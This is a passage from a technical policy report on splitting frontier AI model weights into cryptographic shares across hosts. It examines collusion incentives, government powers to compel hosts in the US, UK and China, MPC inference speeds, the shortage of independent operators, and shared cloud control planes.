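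Proving collusion is therefore a bigger obstacle than funding the deposits, at least for the largest companies. An escrow agent could hold the deposits and let arbitrators decide whether a host had colluded, so the money would be there if the owner won. But a host with a 2.7% chance of losing a $6 billion deposit has an expected loss of only $162 million, far less than the $5 billion it would gain by colluding. At those odds, the deposit would have to be $185 billion to deter it, which is more than any of the three largest companies had.

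## Government orders to several hosts, and placing shares in different countries

A government doesn't have to buy the shares if it can order the hosts to hand them over. Obeying a lawful order is much less risky for a host than taking a bribe, which could lead to prosecution and the loss of its contracts and deposit. The host may also face a penalty if it refuses the order.

In the earlier calculation, a host pooled its share if its part of the prize, aᵢ·V, exceeded its expected loss, Lᵢ. Under an order there is no prize, so the host compares Lᵢ with the penalty for refusing. The order itself often makes Lᵢ small, because many statutes shield complying companies from lawsuits and a gag order keeps customers from finding out and leaving.

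The hosts also don't need to trust each other, or even know that the others have received orders. Each gives its share to the agency, which combines the shares on its own computers. No host has to go first, and none gets proof it could use to claim another host's deposit. An employee who reports the order for a reward may be committing a crime.

An agency still needs a law that allows the demand. Most of the powers described here exist for reading communications or investigating crimes, and no published case appears to involve a share of model weights.

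### PRISM and Section 702

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published slides copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides described PRISM, a programme that collected emails, chats and stored files from nine internet services. Microsoft joined first, in September 2007. Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype and AOL followed, and Apple joined in October 2012. Several of these companies were competitors, yet for almost six years none of them told the public about its orders.

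PRISM shows that one government can send separate secret orders to rival companies, and that their rivalry doesn't expose the orders. But the government sent each company identifiers such as email addresses, and the company handed over only the matching communications. The NSA also wasn't trying to assemble one secret from several pieces.

Yahoo tried to refuse a government order, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and again on appeal in 2008, and it couldn't tell its users about the case until 2013.

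The legal basis for PRISM from 2008 was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let the government direct "electronic communication service providers" to help collect foreign intelligence about non-Americans abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the general procedures once a year but not each target. Providers had to keep the directives secret, and nobody could sue them for complying, but they could ask the court to set a directive aside.

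In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It did so after the court ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old definition. A cloud host was probably covered already, but a landlord that only houses the host's machines may now be covered too.

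Even so, Section 702 is poorly suited to taking an American developer's weights. The government may not use it to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. A French developer with shares on American clouds is more exposed, because a foreign company abroad can be a target. The government would still have to argue that the shares contain foreign intelligence, and no public ruling settles whether a model's weights qualify.

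Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress postponed its April expiry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Existing directives remain in force until they expire, as do the protection from lawsuits and the court's power to punish refusal. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that the court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, which allows the surveillance to continue until March 2027. It adds that the court enforced Yahoo's directive even though the temporary law behind it had lapsed. Unless Congress passes a replacement, the government will eventually need an individual court order for each target. It is less clear whether the government can meanwhile send a new directive to a host that had none when the law lapsed.

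### National security letters and warrants

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. It can use the letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications provider, but not the content of stored files. A letter could help the FBI find out which companies host an owner's shares, but the FBI couldn't use it to obtain a share.

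National security letters usually come with a gag order. In 2004 the FBI sent one to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York. He couldn't reveal that he was the recipient until 2010, or publish the full letter until 2015. Recipients can now demand that the government justify the gag to a judge.

A warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 can compel a company to hand over the content it stores for a customer. The Act covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public, and it defines communications broadly enough that a file uploaded by a customer probably counts. A host that serves only one owner under a private contract may fall outside the Act, but investigators can then use an ordinary search warrant. A judge can forbid the company to tell its customer. In 2016 Microsoft complained that it had received nearly 2,600 such secrecy orders in 18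 months, more than two-thirds of them with no end date.

The main obstacle to using a warrant is that investigators must persuade a judge that the data probably contains evidence of a crime. Wanting the technology isn't enough. They might meet this test if the owner were under investigation or if someone had used the model to commit a crime, although the owner's logs would usually be better evidence than its weights. A host can ask the court to cancel the warrant, and nobody can sue it for complying.

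### Orders to supply technology

The purpose of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, is closer to what a government seeking a model would want. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers. The government can move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, which it does regularly. It can also force a company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions it chooses. The government has barely used the power to allocate since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

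A host sells computing and storage, so the government could plausibly demand priority on its machines. But the share belongs to the owner and the host doesn't sell it, and by default the rules let companies refuse orders for items they don't supply. The Act originally also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

The government might instead order all the hosts to run its prompts through the shared computation, which would let it use the model without rebuilding the weights. A court might treat this as an existing service on new terms or as a new product. Rozenshtein considers the same question contested for Claude.

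The Act has no gag rule of its own. Refusing an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. The Act also protects companies from liability for what they do to comply. When he wrote in February 2026, the Act was set to run through September of that year.

He was writing about a real threat. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to accept Pentagon terms that would have removed the company's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to use the Act to obtain the software without Anthropic's agreement. By Friday, according to Lawfare, they had apparently dropped the idea, and they declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

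Four months later the government used export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody that day.

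On 26 June the department exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department then withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

This kind of order is an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government doesn't publish these letters, but Anthropic was free to announce this one the same evening. Export law exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made that argument in a lawsuit.

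The June order is good evidence that a government will act on a frontier model within hours, using a legal theory it has never used before. It is weaker evidence that a government would seize one, because the department restricted who could use the models and didn't ask for the weights. Hegseth's threat came closer to seizure, but he didn't carry it out.

### British notices and warrants

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the British government can give a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out later warrants, for example by removing encryption it has applied itself. The government can also give notices to companies abroad, and a judicial commissioner must approve each notice first. Recipients need the minister's permission to reveal that a notice exists (*Further provision about notices under section 252 or 253*).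 They can ask for a review or complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national-security cases.

The best-known notice went to Apple. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on users' devices, so Apple can't read the data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had told Apple to maintain access to iCloud data. The order covered users worldwide, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple withdrew the option for new British users later that month. Britain reportedly replaced the notice that autumn with one limited to British users.

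The government tried to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret. The tribunal rejected this in April 2025, but officials still refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed. The tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026, 21 months after the first reports. It hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a hearing in the first half of 2027. In confirming the notice, the tribunal relied heavily on press leaks and public comments by American politicians, including President Trump, so an owner of split weights might wait much longer for confirmation of an order that drew less publicity.

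Apple's option resembles split weights in that it left the company with nothing readable to hand over. The government responded by requiring Apple to keep its access. A similar notice might forbid a model's owner to split the weights, or require the owner to keep a way of rebuilding them in Britain. A notice to a host would achieve less, because a host can be told to remove only the protection it applied itself, and the owner split the weights. No court has considered either possibility.

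A technical capability notice also doesn't give the government access to any data by itself. The police and intelligence services still need a warrant to use the capability, according to Computer Weekly. For a stored share, they would probably need an equipment interference warrant. The Act allows the intelligence services to use one on national-security grounds to obtain communications, equipment data or "any other information", and communications companies have to help. The phrase "any other information" covers a file of random-looking numbers more clearly than the wording of any of the American surveillance laws.

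The government can also give communications companies in Britain a national security notice, which requires them to take whatever steps a minister considers necessary for national security. It may not use a notice mainly to do something that needs a warrant. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* makes conduct required by a notice "lawful for all purposes", so an owner presumably couldn't sue a host for complying.

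### China's general duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when the police or state-security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Neither duty is limited to communications, so they would cover a stored share. Legal scholars disagree about how far the intelligence law applies abroad, but a host in China has no independent court where it can contest a demand.

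An American developer is unlikely to place a share in China. It might consider a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as Alibaba's in Frankfurt, but the parent company would still be subject to Chinese law.

### Why a server's address settles so little

A share stored in Europe is still subject to American law if an American company holds it. In 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to US law to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

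The same rule applies to a share in an American company's Frankfurt data centre. A separate German subsidiary makes little difference if the parent can tell it to copy the file. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public affairs, whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened.

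The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data when that access would conflict with European law. Model shares would count as non-personal data, so a host could cite the Act when challenging an American warrant. But a company facing conflicting laws may break the one with the smaller fine, and European regulators have little chance to object if the order is secret.

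A European owner doesn't guarantee a host's independence either. In the 1980s American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, more than $1.8 million for its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches, although local secrecy laws protected the records. The courts had leverage because the bank also did business in Florida. A German or Swiss host with American customers and an office in New York is in a similar position. The owner of the weights therefore has to check where each host's parent companies, important customers and servers are. Public registers can be misleading, since intelligence services have secretly owned companies.

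The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which each country can send orders directly to the other's providers. The United States has had one with Britain since 2022 and one with Australia since 2024. They cover only serious crime, and the British agreement prohibits either side from intentionally targeting the other's citizens, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* notes. Britain couldn't lawfully use its agreement to collect an American developer's shares just to have them.

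Intelligence alliances could matter more. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War. Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, produced 197 reports from the American PRISM program's data in the year to May 2012, according to documents that Snowden leaked. Two allies that each held a share of a model could combine them without a further order to the hosts. There is no public evidence that these countries have pooled cryptographic shares, and an ally might prefer to keep a frontier model for itself because it is also a commercial asset. Still, an owner who puts its shares in London, Sydney and Toronto is relying on governments that already share intelligence with each other.

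### The owner's own government

A government that can give orders to the owner doesn't need any shares. The owner trained the model and presumably keeps a complete copy, so an order to hand over that copy bypasses the hosts and the threshold. Both actions against Anthropic in 2026 targeted the developer directly.

An owner could delete its own copy after splitting the weights. The owner would then depend on the hosts, and its government could still order it to collect the shares. The owner could give up the right to collect them, but few companies would risk losing a model that took months to train.

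Shares abroad therefore protect an American owner against one move by the American government, which is to obtain the model from the hosts without the owner's knowledge. This protection may be useful because Anthropic publicly resisted the Pentagon in February and published its objections to the June order within hours. An agency that expected such a reaction might prefer to order the hosts to hand over their shares and forbid them to tell the owner.

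Developers outside the United States have more to gain than American ones from choosing hosts under different governments. Suppose the French developer Mistral split a model among three American cloud companies with data centres in Paris. France could order Mistral to hand over the model, and the United States could order all three hosts to hand over their shares. If Mistral replaced two of the hosts with companies that had no American business, the United States could compel only the remaining American host.

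### Whether sending a share abroad counts as exporting the weights

US export rules treat sending controlled technology abroad as an export, even over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to most countries, but the Trump administration then declined to enforce it. The June letter went further for two models by treating remote access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. In three earlier opinions, the Commerce Department had held that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.

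Because a single share reveals nothing about the weights, an owner could argue that a foreign host holding one has received no technology.

Existing rules give the argument some support. Under them, a company that sends technology abroad isn't exporting it if the technology is encrypted from end to end and isn't stored in countries such as China or Russia. An additive share is much like an encrypted file, since the first host's random numbers work as the key to the second host's list. But the exemption applies only if no third party receives the means of decryption, and the other host does receive it. A related rule restricts passing on keys when the sender knows that this will release controlled technology without a licence. The exemption therefore doesn't fit split weights well, and the department has published no ruling on them.

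The foreign host also helps run the model for customers, as well as storing its share. If letting a foreigner type questions into a chatbot can be an export, officials could easily decide that letting a foreign company perform a third of the computation is one too. An owner that received another letter like June's would probably have to drop its foreign hosts at once, whatever their shares revealed, and it would have no way to make sure the hosts erased those shares.

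### Three hosts in three countries

Suppose an American owner places one share in Virginia with an American company, one in Frankfurt, and one in Zurich with a Swiss company that has no American business. The table assumes that a government can compel any host that is in its country or owned by one of its companies, which goes further than the laws clearly allow. It compares two possible hosts for the Frankfurt share, one American-owned and one German-owned with no American business.

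| Who gives the orders | Shares obtained if the Frankfurt host is American-owned | Shares obtained if it is German-owned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, to the hosts | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 |
| United States and Germany | 2 | 2 |
| United States and Switzerland | 3 | 2 |
| Germany and Switzerland | 2 | 2 |
| United States, to the owner | Whole model | Whole model |

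If any two shares can rebuild the model, the United States can get enough shares from the hosts in the American-owned version, even though no two servers are in the same country. With a German owner in Frankfurt, no government can rebuild the model through the hosts alone, but any two governments can do it together. If all three shares are needed, the German-owned version fails only if all three governments cooperate.

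This plan puts no server in Britain, but Britain can give notices to companies abroad. It could try to give one to the American company that holds the Virginia and Frankfurt shares, if that company serves British customers. Enforcing the notice would be much harder than giving it.

The table also includes Germany and Switzerland acting together, a combination that exists only because the owner placed shares abroad. With three American hosts, neither government could order anyone to hand over a share. With one share in each country and a threshold of two, they can rebuild the model together without anyone in the United States knowing. An American owner can avoid this by placing fewer shares abroad than the threshold, which means one if two shares are enough to rebuild the model, or two if all three are needed. This leaves more shares within reach of the American government, but that government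 could already order the owner to hand over the model.

Placing a share abroad also leaves that country's government with fewer shares to steal. If two shares are needed and all three hosts are American, a German agency has to bribe administrators at two of them. If one share is in Frankfurt and the agency can take it by order, it has to bribe an administrator at only one other host. With the earlier figures, the cost of bribes falls from $12 million to $6 million. If each administrator has an even chance of reporting the offer, the agency's chance of success rises from one in four to one in two.

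Each added country can also interrupt the service by ordering its host to stop. In the Shamir-based protocols described earlier, three hosts with a threshold of two must all take part whenever they multiply two secrets, so losing one host stops the model. If each government has a 5% chance of giving such an order in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption that year is about 14%, compared with 5% if all three hosts are in one country.

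Distance also slows the model. Virginia is about 6,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, and a signal in optical fibre takes at least 33 milliseconds to travel between them. If a protocol needs 1,000 rounds of messages for each token, the hosts would wait at least 33 seconds per token. An owner who wants a usable chatbot would have to put the hosts much closer together, often in the same country.

If a host withholds its share, an owner that has kept its own copy of the weights can split them again among new hosts. The withheld share remains dangerous if any of the other old hosts kept theirs, because the old shares can still be combined with each other. The owner would have to trust every remaining host to erase its old share and all backups of it.

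## How many independent operators could host a frontier model

An owner that wants hosts with different parent companies and governments first has to find enough organisations able to run the model. Many could store a share of the weights, but far fewer could run MPC on it at a useful speed. MPC is also fastest when the hosts are close together.

### What each host needs

A host's share of a trillion-weight model takes up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per weight, while the readable model takes up only 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. In a common three-host design, the owner splits each weight into three pieces and gives each host two of them, so each host must store 16 terabytes.

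Holding 8 terabytes in memory takes 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for computation. The chips, their servers and cooling together draw roughly 140 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Hundreds of companies, universities and public laboratories could probably provide that much hardware.

Fast enough links are harder to find. The quickest recent systems use function secret sharing, in which a dealer prepares one-time keys that let the hosts carry out steps such as the sign test with few messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) projects that a model with 70 billion weights would take about 115 seconds to produce one token this way, during which the hosts would exchange 58 gigabytes and use up 1.4 terabytes of keys. To deliver keys at that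 rate, the dealer would need a link of nearly 100 gigabits per second for a single stream of text.

### How fast MPC runs language models

Ma and colleagues ran their two-server system, FuseFSS, on models as large as LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. One pass over a 64-token prompt, enough to produce the next token, took 10.6 seconds and used 160 gigabytes of keys. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default, and hiding them would add work.

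In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) studied the effect of the network and compared function secret sharing with an older method that converts shares into separate bits to work out signs. They ran both servers on one machine and calculated the network delays from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. Their largest language model was BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights and analyses text instead of writing it.

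Larger groups of hosts have so far run only much simpler models. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested its protocols with 11 to 63 parties on image classifiers, the largest being VGG16.

| Model | Hosts | Network | Time for one input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (FuseFSS) | 2 | Local test | 10.6 s |
| BERT-Base, function secret sharing | 2 | 0.02 ms round trip, 50 GB/s | 1.3 s |
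| BERT-Base, function secret sharing | 2 | 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 33 s |
| BERT-Base, conversion to bits | 2 | 0.02 ms, 50 GB/s | 5.2 s |
| BERT-Base, conversion to bits | 2 | 70 ms, 50 GB/s | 182 s |
| VGG16 | 11 | 0.2 ms, 10 Gbit/s | 38 s |
| VGG16 | 11 | 40 ms, 100 Mbit/s | 11 min |
| VGG16 | 63 | 0.2 ms, 10 Gbit/s | 84 s |
| VGG16 | 63 | 40 ms, 100 Mbit/s | 35 min |

Only the VGG16 times include preparation. Mismatches like this are common in the field. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among 62 published systems and found only one pair whose results could be compared directly.

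Speeds have improved since 2023, when PUMA became the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under cryptographic protection. It needed three servers and about five minutes per token. The models run this way have grown much less. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. A model with a trillion weights is 77 times larger. One system has handled 70 billion weights, but it encrypts only part of the computation.

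For a model with 405 billion weights, Das and colleagues project 384 seconds per token with function secret sharing and 2.6 hours with PUMA's method. Extending the same curves to a trillion weights gives about 12 minutes and more than six hours, respectively. Nobody has tested these projections at close to that size.

Many frontier models need less computation than their size suggests, because they consist of many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. MPC can lose this saving. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server learns something about the prompt if it sees which expert is active, but running every expert to hide the choice removes the saving. Their system selects the expert under encryption, and can run a model 63 times larger in about 15 times the time, but it relies on a server that holds the weights in readable form. An owner that wants to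 hide only the weights could let the hosts see which experts are active and accept the leak about the prompt.

Making the rest of the computation visible would be dangerous because a host that saw enough inputs and outputs of a layer could solve for its weights, as with simultaneous equations.

### Why speed pulls the hosts together

Each layer needs many rounds of messages, and a host can't start one round before the last has finished. Ma and colleagues project that FuseFSS would take 3.36 seconds to run BERT-Base with a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds and a link of 1 gigabyte per second, and 9.94 seconds with 4 milliseconds and 400 megabytes per second. The lower bandwidth accounts for 2.67 seconds of the difference. The other 3.91 seconds come from the extra 3.5 milliseconds per round, which implies about 1,116 rounds, or 93 for each of the model's 12 layers.

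Suppose a frontier model has 100 layers and also needs 93 rounds for each, or 9,300 rounds per token. With a delay of 0.5 milliseconds per round, the hosts spend 4.65 seconds per token waiting for messages. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, they spend 651 seconds, or almost 11 minutes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far apart the hosts can be. The next table gives the greatest distance for these two delays and two others.

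| Round trip | Greatest distance | Waiting per token | Waiting for a 500-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 ms | 2 km | 0.19 s | 1.6 minutes |
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | 4.7 s | 39 minutes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 93 s | 13 hours |
| 70 ms | 7,000 km | 11 minutes | 90 hours |

These times don't include any computation, and other protocols would give different numbers. The times that Huang and colleagues report imply roughly 450 rounds for BERT-Base with function secret sharing and 2,500 with conversion to bits. Even at the lower rate of 450 rounds for 12 layers, a 100-layer model would spend over four minutes per token waiting if each round took 70 milliseconds.

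An owner could accept the delay and process many requests at once. Huang and colleagues found that with batches of 128 inputs, the slower method handled 0.49 inputs per second at 0.02 milliseconds of network latency and 0.29 at 70 milliseconds, so distance cuts total output by less than half. Batching could suit a company that wants thousands of documents summarised by next week, but not a chatbot, because each token depends on the one before and every customer still waits the full 90 hours.

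Traffic between sites also costs money. Huang and colleagues use an Amazon price of $0.02 per gigabyte. At that price, the 58 gigabytes that the hosts exchange for one token of a 70-billion-weight model would cost $1.16, and delivering the keys would cost another $28. Two companies in the same building could run a cable between their machines for a flat monthly fee.

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the waiting between servers because it lets one server compute on encrypted data alone. But in the systems that Huang and colleagues tested, the server holds the weights unencrypted, and the encryption protects only the customer's input.

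Putting all the hosts in one building is therefore best for speed, but a single landlord, intruder or search warrant might then reach all of them. Huang and colleagues warn that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when the servers share a site or even a provider, so they treat long-distance links as the normal case. As a compromise, the owner could use separate buildings in the same metropolitan area, with different locks and guards. The hosts would then wait about 25 times as long as they would with a delay of 0.02 milliseconds, and they would still be under one government.

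### Counting the candidates

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5%, which leaves about 24% for everyone else. Ordinary cloud computing is similarly concentrated. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of companies' spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

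The leading developers already rent computing power from these companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main suppliers of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A model's owner could ask its current suppliers to hold the shares of the weights, but several of them also invest in it or compete with it.

Anthropic is a useful test case. The table lists CoreWeave and the five largest owners of computing power, along with some of the ties that were public by the end of 2025.

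| Operator | Tie to Anthropic | Other ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Invested $8 billion | Rents computing to OpenAI |
| Google | Invested about $3 billion; competes with Gemini | Rents computing to Meta |
| Microsoft | Agreed to invest up to $5 billion | Owns about 27% of OpenAI; provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 |
| Meta | Competes with its own models | Rents from Google and CoreWeave |
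| Oracle | No large investment known | Major supplier of OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | No large investment known | Major supplier of OpenAI, which owns some of its shares |

If Anthropic ruled out direct competitors as hosts, it would lose Google and Meta. If it also ruled out investors, it would lose Amazon and Microsoft. That would leave Oracle and CoreWeave, which both depend heavily on contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Two hosts are enough for a scheme that needs both shares, but the model would go offline whenever either host failed.

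Investors might be suitable operators. If a leak reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, a shareholder with a 10% stake would lose $10 billion, so they would have a strong reason to protect the weights. That reason would disappear if Anthropic were close to bankruptcy. Investors might then want to take the model for themselves, and two who held enough shares of the weights could do so without anyone else's consent.

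If investors are allowed, the remaining candidates are Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. But Microsoft has provided most of CoreWeave's revenue, so CoreWeave would be reluctant to refuse it, and it is safer to count the two as one host. This leaves three hosts, which is enough for a two-of-three scheme but not a three-of-five one. All of them are American, so the United States could send orders to them all.

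Smaller clouds are growing quickly, but they often depend on the larger ones. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* names CoreWeave, OpenAI, Oracle, Crusoe and Nebius as the fastest-growing providers outside the top three at the end of 2025. Crusoe built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs machines for OpenAI. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, signed a contract with Microsoft in 2025 worth more than $17 billion. OpenAI also develops frontier models, so a rival developer that used it as a host would have to trust it with a share of the rival's weights.

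### Public laboratories, telecoms companies and sovereign clouds

Some public supercomputers are large enough to hold a share. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, about 65 times what an 8-terabyte share needs. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 similar chips. As far as is publicly known, neither centre sells a competing chatbot or owns part of a frontier developer.

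But Bristol is about 600 kilometres from Jülich, so a round trip takes at least 6 milliseconds. With 9,300 rounds, the two centres would spend nearly a minute per token waiting. They also serve many research groups, so many outsiders have accounts on the machines. An owner would need a separate section of each machine and staff on call at all hours, and the centres' public funders might object to reserving either for one company.

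A government could host a share itself, although it might also want the weights. The owner would have to treat that share as compromised and count how many others the same government could steal or order operators to hand over. Placing another share at a public laboratory in the same country would add little protection.

Telecoms companies have buildings, power and fibre in many cities, and some are buying AI chips. In 2025 Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA announced a data centre in Munich with up to 10,000 AI chips. A telecoms company might be a good third host for an owner whose other hosts are nearby. It has less reason to want a frontier model than Google does, but it is used to carrying out secret government orders.

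Sovereign clouds promise customers control under local law, but they may not be independent of the large cloud providers. In France, S3NS belongs to the defence company Thales but uses Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. If a model's owner placed one share of the weights with Google and another with S3NS, a flaw in Google's software might expose both.

These organisations could provide enough hosts for a slow, private deployment, but no operator could serve a frontier model to millions of people from shares, because the computation is too slow. Das and colleagues find that MPC and similar methods take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long per token as running a large model normally. Even at the low end, 10,000 chips would produce roughly as much text as 10 chips running the readable model, although large batches would recover some of the loss.

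### Why spare hosts are hard to come by

Several of the deterrents described earlier work best with a large pool of hosts. In the scheme by Kelkar and colleagues, using 1,000 hosts reduces each deposit to $20 million. But if each host held an 8-terabyte share in memory, together they would need 100,000 chips to run one copy of the model, and the owner would have to find 1,000 independent companies.

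Scarcity also weakens the threat of losing business. An owner with three acceptable hosts might hesitate to drop one that it only suspected of colluding, because it would have no replacement. Other customers would also have trouble leaving if the remaining clouds had no spare chips. A host could therefore expect to lose less from being caught than one would estimate from its total revenue.

Adding hosts without raising the threshold increases the risk of collusion. With a threshold of three, five hosts can form 10 groups of three able to rebuild the model, while 20 hosts can form 1,140.

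Reducing how much each host must store might bring in more operators. Zhang and colleagues use packed secret sharing, which hides several numbers in one polynomial, so a host stores one share for a whole group of weights. With 63 hosts and 12 weights per share, each host would need about 0.7 terabytes for a trillion-weight model, which fits on nine 80-gigabyte chips. Packing weakens protection against collusion, however. At 12 weights per share, up to 20 hosts can pool their shares without learning anything, compared with 31 hosts at one weight per share and three at 29.

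Eleven hosts with three weights per share also guarantee protection against three colluders. A 63-host setup that guarantees no more than that gains nothing in guaranteed protection from its 52 extra hosts, and on the slow network it takes 35 minutes to produce one image instead of 11. With 12 weights per share, the same 63 hosts take 38 minutes and protect against 20 colluders. The number of hosts matters less than how the owner uses them, but the owner would still have to find 63 that nobody could control as a group.

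## Hosts that are separate only on paper

An owner that can't find enough independent hosts could rent several servers from one cloud company and keep them in different accounts, or even different regions (groups of nearby data centres), but the company would still be a single host. It would run all the servers, so it would have every share and could pool them without anyone's help. Separate accounts would only give the servers separate passwords and bills, and keeping them in a single region would only put them close enough for MPC to run fast.

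### Who could read both shares inside one cloud

Suppose the owner splits the weights into two shares and stores each in a separate account at the same cloud provider. The table shows who could still read both shares.

| Layer | Who could read both shares | What would prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account permissions | The customer's own top administrators | Unrelated accounts with different administrators |
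| Identity service | Anyone who can forge or approve logins for all customers | Separate identity systems |
| Control plane | Engineers who can copy customers' disks or change their settings | Separate control planes with different staff |
| Hypervisor | Staff who run it, and other customers who break into it | Renting whole machines |
| Firmware updates | Anyone who can send updates to all the servers | Separate update systems |
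| Physical access | Technicians and guards, if both servers are at one site | Different sites |

Customers can cause the first problem themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets a customer group its accounts under one management account. When the customer creates a new account this way, AWS adds a role that lets people in the management account use full administrative permissions over the new account. AWS therefore advises customers to limit access to the management account to a few highly trusted people. An owner can avoid the role by opening two unrelated accounts.

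The identity service checks who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. Servers in different regions still share it. In AWS, the part of this service that changes permissions, called the control plane, is in Northern Virginia and serves all commercial regions. Each region has its own copy of the permissions, so it can keep checking requests if Virginia has an outage. But anyone who can change the permissions in Virginia can change them in every region, because the changes spread to every copy.

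The boundary between what AWS calls partitions is stronger. According to AWS's *Partitions*, the commercial regions, the Chinese regions and the US government regions are separate partitions, each with an independent identity system. tecRacer's *Working with AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) describes another partition in Brandenburg, Germany, with its own control plane and a new German parent company. An owner could put one share there and another in an ordinary region. Amazon would still own both, and its engineers presumably write much of the software for both.

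Control planes often hold secrets that work for every customer. In November 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz sent a specially written query to their own database in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft cloud service, and gained control of the gateway that handles customers' queries. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that the gateway could use a signing key to fetch the password-like key of any database, in any account or region. The researchers could have reached even databases that customers had closed to the public internet, because the same gateway enforced that restriction.

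Microsoft blocked the attack within 48 hours, later eliminated the signing key and found no sign that anyone else had used it. An owner is unlikely to keep an 8-terabyte share in Cosmos DB, but other services may have similar keys. A security executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) said that researchers periodically find flaws like this across cloud services.

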